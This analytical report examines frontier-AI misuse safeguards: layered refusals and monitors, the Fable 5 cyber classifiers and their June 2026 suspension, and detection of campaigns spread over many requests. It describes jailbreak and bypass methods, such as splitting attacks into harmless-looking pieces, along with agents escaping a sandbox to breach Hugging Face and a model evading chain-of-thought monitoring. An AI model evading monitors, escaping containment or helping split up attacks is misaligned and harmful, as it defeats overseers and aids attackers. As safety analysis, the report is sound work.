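An engineer testing a browser for flaws and a criminal planning to exploit them may write the same request. The ratio in brackets is then 1, and the text gives no evidence about which of them sent it. Vetting users lowers the odds of harmful intent before the request is read. Suppose that 1 in 100 unvetted users who ask for this kind of help intend harm, compared with 1 in 10,000 vetted users (both numbers are invented). Answering 10,000 such requests from each group would help about 100 attackers in the first and one in the second.

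A verified identity also makes a ban harder to evade and gives the company someone to question or report. But an approved account is more valuable to steal. In 2025, OpenAI listed trusted access among the remaining risks because the system's safety depends partly on participants' own security. It considered the risk minimal given its vetting. Vetting is also likely to be hardest on independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them.

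This division became more important in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits for users without special access. It admits that these limits hinder some legitimate research and that the new model is less useful to these users than its predecessor, even for permitted cyber tasks.

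### When two layers miss the same cases

Harmful content has to get past both the model's refusals and the monitor, so the monitor's value depends on how often it misses the same content the model fails to refuse.

Suppose a model's refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and a separate monitor misses 20%. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the refusals. If the errors are independent, the monitor misses 20 of those 100, so 2% of all the harmful requests get through. If the monitor's 200 misses include all 100, then 10% get through.

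| Share of the model's misses that the monitor also misses | Requests that get past both, out of 1,000 | Combined miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% (independent errors) | 20 | 2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 100 | 10% |

The monitor has 80% recall in every row, so you can't tell from its score on its own test which row describes the real system. The result could also be better than 2% if the monitor were especially good at catching what the model misses.

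The published figures for ChatGPT agent allow a similarly wide range of combined miss rates. The model gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the expert red teamers' prompts. If the two-tier monitor missed about 20% of dangerous exchanges, as estimated above, the combined miss rate would be about 2.4% if the two layers' errors were independent and 12.1% if they overlapped completely. OpenAI measured each layer on a different set of cases and published no combined miss rate, so this range is only illustrative. The most useful missing number is the monitor's recall on exchanges in which the model had already given a harmful answer.

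The layers probably miss some of the same things. OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model's refusals, to define what the monitor should block and to find accounts for review. If the taxonomy wrongly classes a dangerous kind of help as low risk, all three layers will tend to let it through. OpenAI recognised that experts disagree about some boundaries but thought its policy was more likely to block too much than too little. The reasoning monitor's test set also included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the model's refusals and the monitor had both failed in those cases.

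OpenAI trained Astra's refusals and classifiers separately, which should reduce the overlap, but how much has to be measured. The best evidence comes from people who attacked the layers together or switched some of them off.

### What outside testers found

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. This is modest evidence that the layers do not always fail together. FAR.AI also concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

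But FAR.AI warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools, which could become a "single point of failure". Reading the reasoning helps because it may show how the model understood the user's request, but the monitor may get worse if the reasoning becomes less informative. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. That finding concerns misbehaviour by the model. The same ability could also weaken a monitor that looks for misuse by users, depending on how much that monitor relies on the model's reasoning.

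The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had more success than FAR.AI, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. The attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to have the institute test the updated system. The institute had advantages that most attackers lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text. Even so, the attacks show that one method could defeat the layers together.

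The seven patched attacks are not enough to estimate how many remain. OpenAI published only the total, not how many the institute found in each round. Finding six in the first round and none in the last would be much more reassuring than finding them at a steady rate. OpenAI also gave early access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's American counterpart, but reported no separate result from it.

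OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers with relevant PhDs. They made 179 submissions, of which 25 were complaints that the model had refused harmless requests. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it did not say how many fell into each group, so the number of actual failures is unclear.

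In another study, OpenAI tested whether the protected model helped people without a background in biology. Participants took hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents, one quiz with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. With the model, the average score was 5.8 percentage points higher for one biological agent and 0.9 points lower for the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. If the groups are treated as independent, the published confidence intervals still allow a gain of about 15 points for the first biological agent and 11 for the second.

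OpenAI cited this study as evidence that users could not gain much by collecting harmful information a little at a time. Two short quizzes are limited evidence for that claim, because OpenAI's own threat model involves weeks or months of work. The threat model also includes experts, whom the study did not test.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, compares versions of the model that shared an underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. In 2025 OpenAI had classed help with evading the screening of DNA orders as weaponisation, which its models should always refuse. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and by 6 November had an updated version that refused every request on the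 task. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout.

In SecureBio's comparison, the production safeguards stopped the requests even though the model's refusals had mostly failed on this task. But SecureBio's description suggests that the refusals were faulty rather than defeated by an attack. A jailbreak written to hide a request from the model might also hide it from the classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the layers would resist a skilled attacker.

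It also shows why testers need to switch layers off. Someone who tested only the complete product would have seen it refuse every request, without learning that it depended almost entirely on the classifiers. A later change to those classifiers could have exposed an unknown weakness. The earlier GPT-6 Astra checkpoint had not shown this weakness with its classifiers off, so results for one model do not safely carry over to its successor.

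### Judging the layers together

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal use and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it now evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what the model can access. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases.

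Judging the layers together is better than approving each on its own score, but for misuse it still requires evidence about how they overlap. Much of the post concerns a different danger, agents that act against their instructions. OpenAI tightened its controls after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The controls include sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach during training. Sandboxes can keep an agent off the internet, but they don't stop a user from acting on a model's answer.

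The monitoring results for agents need the same careful interpretation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. In a separate September incident, the monitoring flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

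Those times are encouraging for a company monitoring its own training runs, where it has the full record and can stop the work. Misuse by users is harder to contain, because an attacker can spread requests over several accounts, and banning those accounts does not take back an answer the attacker has already read.

OpenAI has since given deeper access to four outside assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The projects the article lists concern model alignment and the monitoring of OpenAI's training, so they are unlikely to show how often the biology and cyber safeguards miss the same user requests.

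## Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers and the June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model had strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic relied on classifiers to stop users from accessing them. Three days after Fable 5's release, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

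The classifiers had to restrict substantial cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which a model must turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable generally available model.

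### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers screen for help with tightly controlled substances that hardly anyone has a good reason to make. But defenders use hacking techniques every day. As with the requests that OpenAI reserves for vetted users, it is often impossible to distinguish a defender from a criminal by the text alone. Anthropic writes that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

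Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while letting it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. This boundary is difficult to draw because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model, so several models may be able to find a vulnerability in September that only one could find in June. Weapons chemistry mostly lacks this problem, since a nerve agent will be as dangerous next year as it is now.

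Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other models cannot | Block until the company can limit access to trusted users |
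| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some dual-use work. For instance, defenders regularly test whether an intruder could evade their detection software, but Anthropic blocks help with evasion because it can do great harm and is often part of real attacks. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware or cheating in games, although Anthropic has separate ones for some such activities.

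Anthropic published this detailed list after the suspension had ended, so outsiders had much less information during the dispute to judge whether the safeguards should have stopped a particular answer.

### The safety margin

Fable 5's cyber safeguards have the same basic design as Anthropic's final weapons safeguards, a linear probe backed by a separate classifier. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because it thinks such tasks enable widespread abuse. On ExploitBench, a test of building browser exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The classifiers seem to detect many attacks only as they take shape. 10a Labs, which tested them before launch, also found that they responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared.

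Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. An example with invented numbers, using logit scores like those in the weapons system, shows why the margin might help. Suppose the system blocks anything scoring above 0, a routine request to check code for flaws scores +1, and a request for a complete attack scores +6. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 2 would let the code check through at −1, but the attack would still be blocked at +4. If Anthropic had set the threshold at +5 to avoid blocking code checks, the same jailbreak would have let the attack through.

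The margin protects only against jailbreaks that shift the score a little. A jailbreak that disguised the attack well enough to lower its score by 8 would get past either threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls jailbreaks that reach only the margin "minor". The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which here means those that unblock most or all cyber tasks. It made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier model.

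### What the margin costs users

When the classifiers flag a request, most versions of the product pass it to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, which is gentler than refusing. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that, with this fallback, Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds as long as the classifiers fire, which a jailbreak is meant to prevent.

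At launch, Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Anthropic admitted to the magazine that it might initially block some harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* likewise reports that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers the classifiers for cyber, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and it does not show how many of the flagged requests were harmless.

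It is tempting to compare 5% with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and conclude that Fable 5's safeguards are a hundred times as intrusive. But a session can contain many exchanges. If each of 50 exchanges had an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in the session would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The true difference per exchange could therefore be much smaller.

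Zvi defends the trade in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unrestricted Mythos 5, so the realistic alternative was getting Opus 4.8 all the time instead of 5% of the time. The argument is good for the average user but weaker for security researchers, who may get Opus 4.8 for most of their work because it falls within the blocked categories. Anthropic recommended that they apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users looser safeguards on Opus 4.8.

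### What the tests found before launch

Anthropic asked several groups to attack the safeguards before release. Some tested Fable 5, and others tested Opus 4.8 with nearly the same protections.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful requests within hours; later, several steps of some longer attacks, but no reliable completion |
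| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five more looking for a universal one | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
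| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

The institute's result is compatible with the unnamed partner's because the tests differed. The partner ran a static test with jailbreaks that were already public, and none worked. The institute's test was adaptive, and its experts developed a new jailbreak within hours. The partner's result therefore mostly shows that Fable 5 resisted attacks Anthropic could have known about. The institute cautioned that its findings were interim and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

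The private bounty adds very little evidence. If submissions succeeded as often as attempts did in the public bounty, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average. Even if Fable 5 had been 25 times as vulnerable, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance of no successes. Unlike Anthropic's own automated attacker, participants in both bounties also could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

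For most of these tests, Anthropic chose tasks that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the difficulty of the task. This is a sensible way to test a block, but it also means that a successful jailbreak in these tests unlocked little that a weaker model couldn't do. Anthropic still counted it as a jailbreak. When Amazon's researchers later found a bypass, Anthropic gave much more weight to what weaker models could do.

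Overall, the tests supported Anthropic's claim that the safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. They gave good reason to expect that someone would find a narrow bypass soon after launch.

### Release and suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only got past the model's conversational refusals, which left the separate classifiers in place. It added that some of the outputs he published had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

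Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, made the finding that led to the suspension. They got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government issued an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

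Anthropic objected the same day in a statement that IT-Online printed. It wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing frontier models. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

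The government's side is harder to describe because much of it reached the public through advisers and unnamed officials. James (2026), in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had warned Anthropic before imposing the controls and that the company refused to fix the problem. Officials feared that the two models' cyber capabilities would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not serious. Both accounts could be true, since a company might not act urgently on a problem it considered trivial.

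Officials also objected to how Anthropic released Fable 5. An executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary process for government review of advanced models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, drawing on Axios reporting, describes anger that Anthropic released the model a week later without waiting for the government to set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government on testing the safeguards before launch. The suspension therefore stemmed partly from a dispute over procedure and trust.

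More than 100 security experts and executives sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could find similar flaws, and that the suspension took good tools from defenders while openly available Chinese models were only months behind. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, raised the same concern about defenders. But The Decoder recalled a 2023 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a jailbreak "could be life or death", which made it harder for the company to play down jailbreaks.

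### The new classifier and the return

Negotiations took more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fables return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

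In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, though a subheading in Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* stretches it to "nearly all known exploits". Anthropic did not publish the number of trials or say how the classifier handled variations on the technique. The result shows that the repair worked, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new bypass.

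Requests that the new classifier blocks fall back to Opus 4.8, which is on Anthropic's list of models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, a blocked user may get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stop it. The new classifier would then do little to reduce harm from this technique, though it does restore the boundary that Amazon's researchers crossed.

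Anthropic said the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about excessive blocking at the first release. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto argued that the returned model would be less useful and less reliable, and blamed the government for the change. Without before-and-after figures, outsiders cannot weigh the loss to legitimate users against the classifier's benefit.

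Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

### What outsiders have confirmed

The parties agree that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards, and that Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and wrote one demonstration of an exploit. There is much less independent evidence about how serious this was.

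Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with weaker models. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts. The signatories of the open letter made a similar point about models in general, but that does not replicate the test. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the original report, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison.

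CAISI, the testing centre within the US Department of Commerce, was the best-placed independent checker. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats the verdict but attributes it to Anthropic. Jacobs reports that CAISI evaluated both versions but doesn't give its conclusions. The verdict therefore appears to be public only through Anthropic, whose product CAISI was testing. If Anthropic has reported it accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the government ordered the suspension.

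The comparison with weaker models also shows only that the answers in Amazon's report were nothing special, not that the technique couldn't produce more advanced ones. The researchers may have stopped once they had shown that a bypass existed. Finding the technique's limits would require trying it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 mostly cannot, such as the Firefox test. In 20 attempts at that test, a bypass that opened up the model's full abilities should produce about 18 working exploits, while one that left the user at Opus 4.8's level should produce about two. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. It may have run a test like this one, but it has not published the result.

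### When is a bypass a failure?

The two sides hardly disagreed about what Fable 5 had done. They disagreed about whether it amounted to a failure of the safeguards.

The government never published a standard, but its actions most naturally suggest that it considers a safeguard to have failed when someone gets an answer the safeguard was supposed to block. There is a reasonable case for this standard. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release without strong classifiers, and an outside team bypassed them within days. One bypass is evidence that others exist, and the next person to find one may not report it. An official who doesn't yet know how much blocked material a bypass exposes may prefer to stop access before investigating.

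Anthropic considers a safeguard to have failed when it lets through something that gives an attacker meaningful help beyond existing tools. It argues that Amazon's finding involved only requests in the safety margin, which the company blocks as a precaution. This standard is more closely tied to actual harm, since a bypass that helps nobody does no damage. It also explains why the company could honestly describe the safeguards as strong while rushing to repair them.

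With a wide safety margin, the two standards give different results. Suppose a classifier must block 20 kinds of harmful task and also blocks 30 kinds of mostly harmless task as a margin. If a new jailbreak has a 2% chance of unlocking each kind, it unlocks an average of 1 kind in total but only 0.4 harmful kinds. Removing the margin would cut the average number of breaches from 1 to 0.4 without making anyone safer. A regulator that punished every breach equally would therefore give companies a reason to block less.

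But Anthropic's standard leaves much to the developer's judgement. The company decided where the margin ended, chose the weaker models for comparison and graded the result, all after the bypass became known. Its published categories put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block, yet it described the whole episode, including the exploit demonstration, as routine defensive work. These statements are consistent only if showing that a flaw can be exploited is different from developing a usable exploit. Security professionals draw that distinction, but Anthropic's list does not define where the line falls. If Anthropic had published a definition before release, both sides could have checked the finding against it.

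### What changed with Fable 5.1

Two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with looser restrictions. Its *System Card* (2026) states that anyone may use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Defenders usually have the source code of what they protect and attackers often don't, so this rule separates the two groups better than the wording of a request would. Some of what the June classifiers blocked as a precaution is now allowed, so getting it no longer counts as a bypass.

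Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding work than Fable 5, though more than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. The company kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5. On the company's own set of harmful cyber exchanges, the classifiers had recall at the top of the scale. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

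Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI models, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, its attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but no scenario ended in a working exploit. Anthropic's policy now explicitly permits identifying vulnerabilities and writing inputs that demonstrate them.

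Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one case the model had only found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had assembled their material through requests that each looked harmless. Four of these ten cases ended in a working exploit, after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone, but it reports no test of this. It says its policy allowed each individual request in the four cases, so a monitor that judged requests separately would have had no reason to block them.

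## Detecting misuse spread over many requests

A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can miss a whole campaign even if it scores each exchange correctly, as the harmless-looking requests in Trajectory Labs' tests illustrate. Listing the services on a company's network is routine work for an administrator, but it looks like part of an attack when the same user does it to 30 companies, tries passwords taken from one of them, and then asks for help sorting a stolen database.

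To find such a pattern, a company needs offline monitoring across sessions and accounts, which means that somebody has to keep the users' conversations.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is running an attack, and that each request in the attack is only 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user (both numbers are invented). If each request counts as separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives

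odds of an attack after n requests = odds before × 1.2ⁿ.

One such request means almost nothing, but a hundred of them multiply the odds by about 83 million. The monitor can use this evidence only if it can connect the requests to each other:

| What the monitor can connect | Requests | Probability of an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| A single exchange | 1 | 0.001% |
| One of ten accounts that share the work equally | 10 | 0.006% |
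| 30 days of a campaign that sends one request a day | 30 | 0.24% |
| The whole campaign | 100 | 99.9% |

The 99.9% figure is much too high for real traffic. A professional hired to test a network also sends a hundred requests that resemble an attack, so requests after the first few add little evidence about whether the sender is an attacker. The table still shows why an attacker would use several accounts or spread the work over months.

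Connecting accounts is hard. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, gives examples of two opposite problems. An Iranian malware developer worked through free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. Another account, which produced a grant application for poxvirus research, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so adding up the evidence for that account would have combined all of those customers' activity. Investigators can look for shared infrastructure, such as the commercial VPN exit found in two linked Chinese surveillance cases, but innocent people use commercial VPNs too.

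### GTG-1002 and the operation against 50 organisations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, which consisted of scouting networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and sorting stolen data.

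The group's software broke each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for security firms. At its busiest, the operation performed several actions per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but does not specify whether the trigger was speed, volume or something else.

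Anthropic also does not say when the operation began. Some of the work continued across sessions over several days, so the operation lasted at least that long. Anthropic acknowledges that the operators avoided detection long enough to launch their campaign. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, informed the authorities, and notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate. It also improved its cyber classifiers and started work on early detection of autonomous attacks.

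The operation against roughly 50 organisations was broader. Anthropic disclosed it in September 2026 and calls it GTG-10007. Anthropic believes the Chinese-speaking operators live in Changsha, and it identified two of them as undergraduates. The operators used Claude to attempt intrusions, develop malware, scout foreign government networks, gather intelligence from public sources and look for unknown flaws in security products. They took student data in bulk from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and gained access to a retailer's live systems.

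Here a lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions. This helped them resume an attack. It might also help a monitor, since a resumed session could begin with a written record of the campaign.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but it has not disclosed how it found GTG-10007 or how long the operation ran. One of the operation's research workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month, so it probably lasted at least a month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) uses the case to illustrate why companies need monitoring across requests. The case is a good example of misuse spread over many sessions, but we cannot count it as a success for that kind of monitoring without knowing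 how Anthropic found it.

Anthropic found a smaller case after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The user's Anthropic account mass-produced Kenyan political posts in batches of 50 and made them look like spontaneous opinion. Anthropic thinks the posts did not reach or influence any real people. The user also advertised shops this way and, unlike GTG-1002, did not generate traffic at machine speed. The useful evidence was the operator's history at another company, which Anthropic could not have found in its own logs.

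Other operators deliberately divide their work between providers. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and used other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each of Claude's conversations looked like ordinary role-play, because the fraud was in telling users that the personas were human.

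### What threat reports can prove

These cases show that some misuse gets past live safeguards and that Anthropic finds some of it later. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic reports that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the job into pieces. A weapons team in Yemen also split its work across sessions. The team used Claude to help write guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned the team.

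The reports can't show how much misuse Anthropic never finds. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case, which is expected in a report on disrupted operations. It also chose the cases because they were notable and new, so their number does not measure how common misuse is. If its next report describes twice as many operations, attackers may have become more active, or investigators may have become better at finding them.

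Outside tips offer one way to estimate recall. Besides OpenAI's tip, Anthropic credits All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, with leading it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. If outsiders reported 20 operations in a year and Anthropic had already found 12 of them, its recall would be about 60%, provided that it and the outsiders find operations independently. They probably don't, because an operation careless enough for journalists to notice is likely easier for Anthropic to notice too. The true recall would therefore tend to be lower than 60%. Anthropic's report gives neither number, so the company's recall in real use remains unknown.

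Anthropic also found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable or Mythos models. This is only weak evidence that their safeguards work, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months covered, and Anthropic would also have found nothing if its monitoring had missed an operation. Better evidence comes from employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, who tried to train their own model on Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems. They gave up after Fable's safeguards interfered, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards there weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore apparently had an effect, though partly by shifting the misuse to other models.

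Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts. In July 2026, Microsoft independently described the theft and malware methods that a Russian espionage group used through hotel Wi-Fi. This supports Anthropic's account of the attacks but not its account of how the group used Claude.

Late detection also limits what a ban can achieve. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they used a victim's AI access key for roughly three weeks. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models and works without Claude.

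Live classifiers can give offline investigators a place to start. In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic's safeguards had stopped all the exchanges concerned, but the company still investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' requests by using a service with zero data retention, under which the provider checks each exchange and then discards it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

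### Why Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days

A monitor has little to compare when the provider retains no customer traffic. Anthropic therefore stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, and kept their traffic for 30 days. In its September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that it can detect the most sophisticated misuse only by comparing activity across time and accounts. Stolen credentials are a particular problem because a thief's requests may look ordinary individually and stand out only when compared with the real customer's usual behaviour.

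Storage also lets investigators search past activity. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

The case for storing data is stronger than the case for storing it for exactly 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" without defending 30 days in particular. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties in 2026 used stolen keys for a month, so a 30-day store could have held nearly the whole campaign. It would hold only a small part of a year-long weapons project.

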